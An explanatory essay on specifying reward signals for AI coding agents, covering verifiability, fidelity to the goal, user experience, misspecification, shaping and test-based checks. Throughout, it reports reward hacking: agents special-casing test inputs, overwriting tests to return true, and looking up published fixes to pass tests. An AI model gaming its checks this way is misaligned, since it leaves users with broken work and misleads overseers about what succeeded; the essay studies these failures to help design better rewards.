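# Specifying reward signals for AI agents: verifiability, fidelity to the goal and user experience

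## What a reward signal is and the three demands made on it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scoring procedure turns the attempt into a number called the reward signal, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more common. Since late 2024, AI developers have increasingly used this method to train agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out a task through a sequence of actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Someone has to decide what earns the reward, and the trained agent depends heavily on that decision.

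### How a reward changes behaviour

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces reward signals with the example of a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule that turns a reading into an action, starts out essentially random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, so the policy learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, even though the designer specified only the reward.

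Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt; $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$; $r$ is the reward; and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The expectation averages over randomness in the policy's choices and in how the world responds. With language models, designers usually set $\gamma$ to 1 and give one score $R(\tau)$ to the whole response, so the objective becomes the average score, $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. They often subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, to preserve the useful abilities it already has.

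The loop is much the same for a coding agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes taking a programming problem, running a group of attempts at it, and updating the model according to the quality of the solutions. Algorithms of this kind compare each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the two passing attempts more likely and the two failing ones less likely. If all four score 1, the model learns almost nothing from them.

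The algorithm receives a number without the reasons for it. Cursor's team also applies the final reward to everything the model wrote during the attempt, so a pointless detour on the way to a good solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, detours should become rarer if they make success less likely, but the reward does not discourage detours that leave the score unchanged.

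### From human preferences to checkable outcomes

The early reward signals for language models came from people's opinions. As Lambert recounts, in 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of agents playing Atari games and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In 2022, OpenAI used this method on written answers to train InstructGPT, with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method.

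Some tasks allow a more exact reward than a model of people's preferences can give. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report by Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, kept the training objective but replaced the learned reward model with a function that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem. The report called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". DeepSeek's R1 model made the approach famous soon after. Coding agents were a natural next step, because automated tests can check the code they write.

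Many training recipes now use both preferences and deterministic checks, and for open-ended work they add rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that another language model scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a deterministic check can settle whether an answer is correct, but the designer still has to choose whether to reward style, consistency or brevity as well, and by how much.

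### Verifiability, fidelity and user experience

A reward that a computer can calculate is usually a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants but can differ from it. The essay *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an agent that earns points when its code passes the tests, and can collect them by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true". Three demands on the reward follow from this, and people too often confuse them.

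*Verifiability* is how easily and consistently a procedure can determine, from recorded evidence, whether an attempt met a criterion. "Every row of the exported file has a date in it" is very easy to verify because a script can check the file in milliseconds and give the same answer each time. "The code is easy to maintain" is hard to verify because engineers need time to read the code and may disagree. A designer can make a criterion more verifiable by doing work in advance. Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a proposed answer to a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and that test cases make code similarly easy to check.

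Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: agreement about what a good solution is, fast checking, the capacity to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score. Wei uses "low noise" to mean that the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution, which is separate from verifiability. A test with a wrong expected value is perfectly verifiable, since it returns the same verdict every time with almost no effort, but it is useless as a guide because that verdict is wrong.

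*Fidelity* is how well the reward's ranking of the agent's possible behaviours matches the goal's ranking, where the goal is what the designer and the user want done, whether or not anyone has written it down. A fully faithful reward $R$ gives $R(a) > R(b)$ whenever behaviour $a$ ranks above behaviour $b$ under the goal. Fidelity is defined by rankings because the group comparison depends on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change training. The size of the differences also matters, because it affects how strongly training favours one behaviour over another. The definition includes all possible behaviours because training keeps producing new ones. A reward may correctly rank everything a weak agent does but wrongly rank a trick that only a stronger agent finds.

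*User experience* is what it is like for a person to work with the agent, including the effort, waiting and interruptions involved and how much clarity and control the person has. Two agents can deliver identical code and still differ greatly in user experience. Developers complain mostly about problems of this kind. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. In 90.5% of these episodes, the agent had demanded extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust, but had not damaged the code or the project. A language model assigned these severity labels and matched human experts only 64% of the time, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the imbalance is very large.

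Verifiability describes a check, fidelity describes how the reward relates to the goal, and user experience is part of the goal.

### One request, three results

Real requests to coding agents tend to be short. In the benchmark that Cursor's team built from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks the team examined. Suppose a user makes a typical request: "dates are broken in the export". The agent makes three attempts, and each earns a reward of 1 if all the project's tests pass and 0 otherwise.

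| | What the agent did | Bug fixed? | Reward | Demand that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | Edited one file, special-casing the inputs that the tests use | No | 1 | Fidelity: the reward is too generous |
| Result B | Edited two files and fixed the cause, but failed a test that demands one exact error wording | Yes | 0 | Fidelity: the reward is too harsh |
| Result C | Fixed the cause, rewrote 40 files and asked the user five needless questions | Yes | 1 | User experience |

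Most users would rank B first, C second and A last. The reward ties A and C for first and ranks B last, so it reverses two of the three pairwise preferences and ties the third. The group's average reward is 2/3, so A and C are each 1/3 above average and B is 2/3 below. Training on this group would push the policy towards special-casing and sprawling rewrites and away from the clean repair.

Both fidelity failures occur in practice. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), an automated reviewer read the training attempts of one of Alibaba's language models and flagged 30% of them for fitting code to the visible tests, as Result A does. The flagged attempts still passed less often than average. The paper also shows a task whose whole instruction is "Code to delete a dataset" but whose test requires an output message with a spelling mistake. An agent that deletes the dataset but spells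 the message correctly fails, as Result B does.

The table leaves out verifiability because it holds in all three rows. The tests are quick and would give the same results if run again. Verifiability would fail if the tests were replaced by an experienced engineer who read each change and decided whether the agent had fixed the cause. The engineer would probably put A and B in the right order, but would take too long. A modest training run might have 10,000 tasks with eight attempts at each. At ten minutes per attempt, the engineer would need over 13,000 hours, or between six and seven working years.

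Developers recognise Result C's faults. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 51% said they step in when an agent changes more than they requested, and 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review. C also asked five questions whose answers it didn't need. Some questions are useful, and 57% of those surveyed wanted the agent to pause when instructions are ambiguous. "Dates are broken" is fairly ambiguous, so a single question about the format the user expects could save a lot of time.

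### Is user experience not simply part of the goal?

User experience is part of fidelity to the goal. The user wants the dates fixed without spending an afternoon reviewing 40 files, so a reward that ignores the 40 files is unfaithful to that extent. On a strict reading, Result C is a third failure of fidelity. The case for treating user experience separately is practical and depends on how one measures user experience and whom one asks.

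Tests check the code when the agent has finished, but most of what Result C did to the user happened before then. A designer who cares about user experience therefore has to look at the trajectory and the user's reactions. Cursor's team does this with extra rewards for communication and coding style, penalties for habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished, and a length penalty that counts tool calls and turns as well as text. Tang and colleagues have some evidence that code correctness and user experience vary separately. Sessions in which agents broke a developer's explicit constraints contained faulty code less often than chance would predict, and the share of complaints about broken constraints grew while the share about faulty code shrank. They suggest that current rewards may favour correct code because it is easier to measure. They cannot test that explanation with their logs, but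 it fits the date example reasonably well.

The other difference is that the right number of interruptions depends on the user, whereas a date in the exported file is right or wrong whoever opens it. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they give their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation came from neither, and how much independence people give an agent is only a rough guide to what they find pleasant. In a much smaller survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up. An agent that matched the average of such varied preferences could suit few of these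 users.

### The Qwen Team's three dimensions

The Qwen Team instead grades a verifier, meaning any procedure that scores an attempt, on three properties. Scalability is whether it can produce verdicts cheaply in the numbers that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the verdicts reflect. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay faithful across unusual inputs and as the agent gets better at earning reward. The team claims that most existing methods achieve only two of the three. Unit tests scale and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of the user's intent. Language models acting as judges scale and are faithful, but an agent can exploit them as it improves. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are never enough of them.

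Scalability is close to the "cheaply" in the definition of verifiability, which also requires the verdict to be repeatable and rest on recorded evidence. Fidelity as defined here covers both faithfulness and robustness, because it concerns the ranking of all possible behaviours, including those a stronger agent will discover. Separating the two helps show whether a reward was wrong from the start or went wrong during training. The team counts user experience as intent rather than as a separate dimension, and it makes up 9.3% of the checklist items the team uses to score web pages.

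The two-out-of-three claim is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a finding, because the team argues for it without measuring the three methods against each other on all three dimensions. *Veritas* (2026), a later paper on generating verifiers, makes a similar point but supports it with a citation. Some of the evidence also counts against the claim. When the Qwen Team trained an agent on test results with no monitoring, nearly 29% of its attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests while showing signs of a shortcut, such as looking up the published fix, so calling tests "relatively robust" seems generous. Expert review is also vulnerable, since 51% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they struggle to spot problems in plausible-looking code, which is what an agent would learn to write if their approval were the reward.

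Robustness also depends on the agent as much as on the verifier. The same tests may be safe with an agent that never tries to special-case the inputs and unsafe with its successor a few weeks later. The team therefore concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve.

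## Writing down the goal and testing a reward against it

A designer can catch many faults in a reward before training. The designer first describes good and bad outcomes in ordinary words, then ranks a few concrete trajectories by that description, writes a reward, and checks whether the reward ranks them in the same order. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends much the same procedure. The designer picks the simplest measurable outcomes that separate success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, and adjusts the weights until the two rankings match. Knox offers this only as a sketch, because the field has no established best practice.

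### Ranking the three results

For the broken date export, the designer might write that the dates are right in every user's file, the change is small enough to review, and the agent asks only what it needs to. By that description, B (the clean repair) is best, followed by C (the repair with 40 rewritten files) and then A (the special-casing that leaves the bug in place). Suppose the designer then tries to discourage sprawling rewrites by changing the reward to 1 if the tests pass, minus 0.01 per file changed.

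| | Tests | Files changed | Reward | Place by reward | Place by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | Pass | 1 | 0.99 | 1st | 3rd |
| Result C | Pass | 40 | 0.60 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Result B | Fail | 2 | −0.02 | 3rd | 1st |

The reward's order is exactly backwards. The new penalty made it slightly worse, because A and C used to tie and now A is ahead.

Changing the weights will not help. Let the reward be $a$ for passing the tests minus $c$ per file changed. C beats A only if $c$ is negative, which rewards the agent for changing more files. B then beats C only if $a$ is also negative, which rewards the agent for failing the tests. With $a = -1$ and $c = -0.01$, the reward is absurd but still ranks all three results correctly, so three trajectories are too few for a test. Suppose we add a Result D, which fixes the cause in two files and passes everything. The designer would rank D equal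 to B, but no values of $a$ and $c$ can do that while keeping the other three results in the right order.

The fault is in the tests. If the designer adds dates that the agent hasn't seen, and stops requiring one exact error wording, A fails and B passes. With both changes, the original weights give B and D 0.98, C 0.60 and A −0.01, which is the right order.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a number between −1 and 1:

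$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. On Results A, B and C, the reward based only on passing tests scores −0.82, the version with the file penalty scores −1, and the version with repaired tests scores 1.

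The ranking should include gambles, because an agent doesn't do the same thing every time. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The reward matches their ranking on the other five pairs, so the score is 0.67.

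In a study where 11 practitioners chose between two rewards, the share of choices that led to better agents rose from 65% to 93% when they could see this score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of trials when the practitioner had seen the score and in 20% when they had not. That gap is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Tuning was still laborious with the score, taking 44 adjustments on average compared with 50 without it.

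It is unclear how many trajectories are enough. In the small grid world of the 2025 study, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 preferences about play in a racing game, and the score predicted success only once the set was large enough.

Comparing even one well-chosen pair of outcomes can reveal a flaw in a reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published rewards for self-driving cars to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, because the reward for progress along the road outweighed the penalty for the collision.

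### Three kinds of misspecification

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort errors in specifying a reward into three kinds. Their main example is a simulated road where a learned policy controls a few cars among many human-like drivers. The true goal is short commutes with gentle acceleration.

- **Misweighting** means that the reward has the right parts in the wrong proportions. If the penalty for acceleration is too small, the cars burn too much fuel.
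- **Ontological misspecification** means that the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as the average speed of the cars in place of the average commute time.
- **Scope misspecification** means that the reward measures over too small an area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

All three problems can occur in the date export example. The reward is misweighted if the penalty for changing files is too small to deter a 40-file rewrite. Rewarding "the tests pass" in place of "the dates are right" is an ontological error. The reward has the wrong scope if the test suite covers the export but not the import code that the agent also edited.

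Pan and colleagues tested what happens with faulty proxy rewards as agents become more capable. They wrote nine such rewards across four simulators (traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on each, and scored the agents on the true reward. They mostly varied network size, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, but also ran some tests with longer training, finer control or better observations. The experiments predate today's coding agents and used comparatively small networks.

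In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. The clearest case is a highway merge where the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed and the average speed rose. But the people on the ramp were stuck, and the average commute got much longer.

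Only one of the four misweighted rewards failed in this way, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the single scope error. These are too few cases to support a rule, especially since one of the misweighted rewards that didn't fail with larger networks did fail with longer training. (There are also theorems about proxies that omit part of the goal.) Greater capability wasn't always harmful. In one version of the Atari game, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward.

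Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the environments, including some where the agent ended up exploiting the proxy, so a designer can't rely on a positive correlation to rule out exploitation. The ranking test should include trajectories that no agent has produced yet, such as a car parked on the ramp. The 2022 evidence for this came from simulators, but in a more recent case, the Qwen Team's coding agents looked up published fixes.

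### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers instead write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward until they like the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. A reward tuned like this can overfit, working well with the algorithm and settings used for tuning but badly with others.

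Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and must avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. They changed one setting and ranked them again. The correlation between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One reward did roughly five to twenty times better when the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.8 than when it was 0.99.

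They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for this task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that solved the task, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Overfitting was common. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose criterion for overfitting, since the researchers replaced each person's own algorithm and settings with standard ones. The choices transferred poorly, but the rewards may still have suited the setups people chose them for.

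The main cause of invalid rewards was misunderstanding how reward accumulates. Most participants (83%) scored each state by how good it seemed. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers rank the states reasonably, but training maximises total reward, and an agent can collect 0.3 on most steps by standing at the water and drinking. The best policy under this reward therefore never goes to eat. A coding agent that got a small bonus every time it ran the tests would have a similar incentive to keep running them.

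Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about which outcomes matter, and when the designer is tuning hints that are separate from the statement of the goal.

### Eight checks on a written reward

Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks from their review of 19 papers on driving. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign. The examples in the right-hand column apply the checks to a coding agent.

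| Check | What it looks for | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of working, with no guarantee that it leaves the goal intact | A bonus for each test run |
| Mismatched preferences | A pair that people and the reward rank differently | Result A above Result B |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Gambles that people would refuse | Ten fixed bugs outweigh one deleted database |
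| Learnable loophole | A bad habit in trained agents that the reward encourages | Special-casing the test inputs |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that people care about and the reward ignores | Needless questions cost nothing |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Penalties for both files and lines changed |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning to make one setup perform well | A file penalty adjusted until one model behaves |
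| Incomplete description | Unstated details of the task | No record of the time limit |

The risk check uses a little algebra. Take a bad outcome $\tau_A$, a safe default $\tau_B$ and a good outcome $\tau_C$, and let $G$ be the total reward for each. The designer solves

$$G(\tau_B) = p\,G(\tau_C) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_A)$$

for $p$, the chance of success at which the reward makes the gamble and the safe default equal. If a fixed bug earns 1, doing nothing earns 0 and deleting the user's database earns −10, then $p$ is 10/11. The reward treats one deleted database for every ten fixed bugs as no worse than leaving the code alone, and few users would agree.

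None of the nine driving rewards passed. Under every one, a car could crash more often than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be rated acceptable. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as that estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.) One argument for lenient penalties is that a beginner facing a large penalty for crashing may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better policy, or can add temporary guidance and keep it separate from the real reward. Few designers did so. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, and none of the eight that the researchers examined in detail separated this guidance from the real reward.

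### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Designers add hints because a reward that arrives only at the end can be hard to learn from. In Knox's example of a hint that goes wrong, an agent on a grid should reach a goal square as fast as possible, and the designer gives it 1 point for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The agent can earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

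Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state looks, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains points when it makes progress and loses them when it moves back. On the grid, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the agent then gains 1 point for a step toward the goal, loses 1 for a step away from it, and gains nothing overall by going back and forth.

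Adding up the hints over a whole attempt of $T$ steps shows why the best policy stays the same:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition for tasks that end. The remaining term is the same for every attempt from the same starting point, so it can't change how those attempts rank. A poorly chosen potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the ranking either. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

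For the date export, the potential might be 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent has reproduced the bug, 0.5 once it has found the cause, and 0 at the end. The agent receives 0.2, then 0.3, and loses 0.5 when it finishes. The file penalty, by contrast, belongs in the reward itself and should affect the ranking, because users want fewer files to review.

Because of this cancellation, the hints have no effect on some coding agents. If the training algorithm sees only the total score of each attempt and compares it with the group's average, the hints add the same constant to every score. They help only when the algorithm credits individual steps. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for several such algorithms, the hints have the same effect as better starting estimates of how valuable each action is. They change where learning begins but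 not which policy is best, so they can't repair a bad reward. A reward that ranks Result A first will still rank it first after a potential is added.

Language models now write some rewards, and the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged often doesn't cover them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that two such systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, produce rewards of a more general form, so a bad suggestion from the model can change which policy is best. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate but may still alter which trajectory ranks higher, and a bonus on every step can favour unnecessarily long attempts.

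### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these methods try to get the reward right before training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer will miss something. It treats the written reward as evidence about the goal, and only in the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice, an engineer, writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She pictures only dirt paths and lawns, so her reward doesn't account for lava, and a robot that takes it literally may later drive through some. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the places Alice pictured, so the robot can't infer her view of lava from the missing penalty.

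The formal version describes a reward by its weights on features such as steps taken or squares of grass crossed. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really means, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she had in mind. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

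Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ counts its features, and $\pi$ describes how a robot given $\tilde{w}$ would behave. In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly like in $\tilde{M}$, and $\beta$ sets how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\, P(w^*)$$

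$\tilde{M}$ contains no lava, so the count for lava is zero whatever Alice writes, and lava's true weight drops out of the first formula. The robot learns that Alice dislikes grass but stays as uncertain about lava as before.

That uncertainty matters only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the robot thinks the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A four-step route across one square of lava earns −14, −4 or 6, an average of −4. A six-step route around it always earns −6. A robot that maximises its average reward would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make their robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it goes around.

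In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The advantage was smaller when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The designers were also simulated. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them as independent evidence, so no single reward has to work in every environment.

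Booth and colleagues' study supports the basic idea, since participants' rewards worked much more often in the easy layout than in the hard one. It also counts against the simple model of Alice's mistakes, which treats errors as random, because most participants made the systematic error of scoring states without thinking about totals.

The method has other limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold, and they suggest it would be better for the robot to ask the designer. The true reward also has to be among the candidates the robot considers, which in their version are all weighted sums of features. Finally, the calculation requires working out how a robot would behave under many possible rewards. For a coding agent, that could mean a separate training run for each reward.

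Inverse reward design would help with only some of the faults in the date example. If the designer pictured only honest repairs, passing the tests would always have coincided with getting the dates right, so a cautious agent would look for a fix that does both and would not special-case the inputs as in Result A. The requirement for one exact error wording is harder to correct this way, because it makes the reward wrong for the kind of repair the designer did picture. An agent that assumes the reward works well for those repairs would conclude that the designer cares about the wording.

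## Building an automatic check and measuring its errors

Many of the tests used to reward coding agents come from past bug fixes. Developers who fix a bug in a public project often submit tests with the fix, so the change contains everything a training task needs: a problem, one working solution and a way to check other solutions.

### From a merged change to a reward

*The Verification Horizon* describes an automated pipeline that makes such tasks in bulk. It starts from a merged pull request (a code change that a project's maintainers have accepted) that links to a report of the problem.

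1. Split the merged change into a fix patch, which alters the program, and a test patch, which alters the tests.
2. Restore the project to its state before the fix, in a container with all the software it needs.
3. Apply the test patch alone and run the tests. They must fail, because the bug is still there.
4. Apply the fix patch as well and run them again. Now they must pass.
5. If either run gives the wrong result, have an agent repair the checking script.
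6. Give the agent in training the problem description and the unfixed project, run the tests on its result, and pay 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar construction for SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real Python issues. This construction also includes regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and catch repairs that break something else.

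Steps 3 and 4 show only that the tests can distinguish the broken program from the developers' own repair, not that they judge other repairs correctly. In the date example, a test that requires one exact error message passes both steps because the developers' version uses that message. A suite that tries only one date also passes both steps.

### Which tasks come with a check

An automatic check is attractive mainly because it saves time. Checking the 80,000 attempts in the training run imagined earlier by hand would take an engineer years. If the tests take a minute and 1,000 copies run at once, they finish in 80 minutes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, adds in its *Research Update* (2025) that developers can reuse the same tests on every new system.

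Some fields have even better checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) gives formal proofs as the purest case, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. It also cites FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them, a method that has produced new mathematics. Checking is harder in chemistry. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably separate correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

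Even a proof assistant such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem someone meant to pose. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make this point in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers.

Software tests can easily check what a function does, but not how well it is documented. Much code has few or no tests. For its study, METR had to select issues that came with tests, and it notes that these may be more clearly defined than ordinary work. A training set built from tested changes is probably skewed towards clearly defined work for the same reason.

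### How many of the rewarded attempts are good

Suppose a check passes 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. Whether a pass means much depends on how common good attempts are. If a share $g$ of attempts are good, the share of rewarded attempts that are good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9\,g}{0.9\,g + 0.1\,(1-g)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts that are good | Good attempts that pass | Bad attempts that pass | Share of passes that are good | Share of fails that are good |
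|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% | 31% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 5% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. On an easy task, nearly all rewards go to good work, though almost a third of the attempts it rejects deserved to pass. On a task where one attempt in twenty succeeds, two-thirds of rewards go to bad work.

Group training makes this worse. If attempts are independent and only 5% are good, a group of eight contains no good attempt 66% of the time. The check will still pass at least one attempt in 57% of those groups. So about 38% of all groups on this task reward only bad work, compared with about 3% when 30% of attempts are good. Designers want hard tasks because an agent has the most to learn from them, but a pass is least trustworthy on those tasks.

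Training can still work when only 32% of rewarded attempts are good, if the check's errors are random. Each good attempt still has a 90% chance of reward, compared with 10% for each bad one. The 95 bad attempts that passed were wrong in many different ways, and most attempts like them will fail next time. If all 95 instead used one shortcut that the check always passes, the error rates would be the same, but training would favour the shortcut. It would earn reward 100% of the time, compared with 90% for a correct repair, and would be about twice as common. A designer can't distinguish these two situations from the error rates alone.

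### What each error teaches

When the check passes a bad attempt (a false positive), training reinforces that attempt and the behavior that led to it. If the reward is either 1 or 0, a lucky guess or a half-finished repair that passes the check gets the same reward as a sound solution.

False negatives mostly deprive the agent of chances to learn. If a test rejects every correct repair, all eight attempts score 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the test rejects only some, training pushes the agent away from those and towards the correct repairs it happens to accept. Gupta and Joshi report a case where a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. In another study in their survey, correcting a mathematics checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

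Whether a check more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones depends on what it compares and who wrote it. Rules that match a mathematical answer against a key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, often because of formatting. Tests of short programs tend to accept wrong ones. When researchers expanded the tests in one popular set 80-fold, pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the measure. But tests taken from real software repairs often reject correct work.

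### Tasks whose tests do not match the instruction

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. The Qwen Team therefore built a judge that inspects the task itself before any training. The judge is an agent that can open the project, run commands and read the tests, and it answers two questions:

- Is the instruction clear enough, together with the project, for someone to solve the task?
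- Do the tests check what the instruction asks for?

Some of the instructions the automatic check has to catch are a few words long or refer to a private Slack conversation. Some of the tests cover functions unrelated to the instruction.

The team compared the judge with human annotators. Precision is the share of tasks the judge approved that the annotators also approved. Recall is the share of tasks the annotators approved that the judge also approved.

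| What the judge receives | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task, project and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Also worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Also the developers' fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

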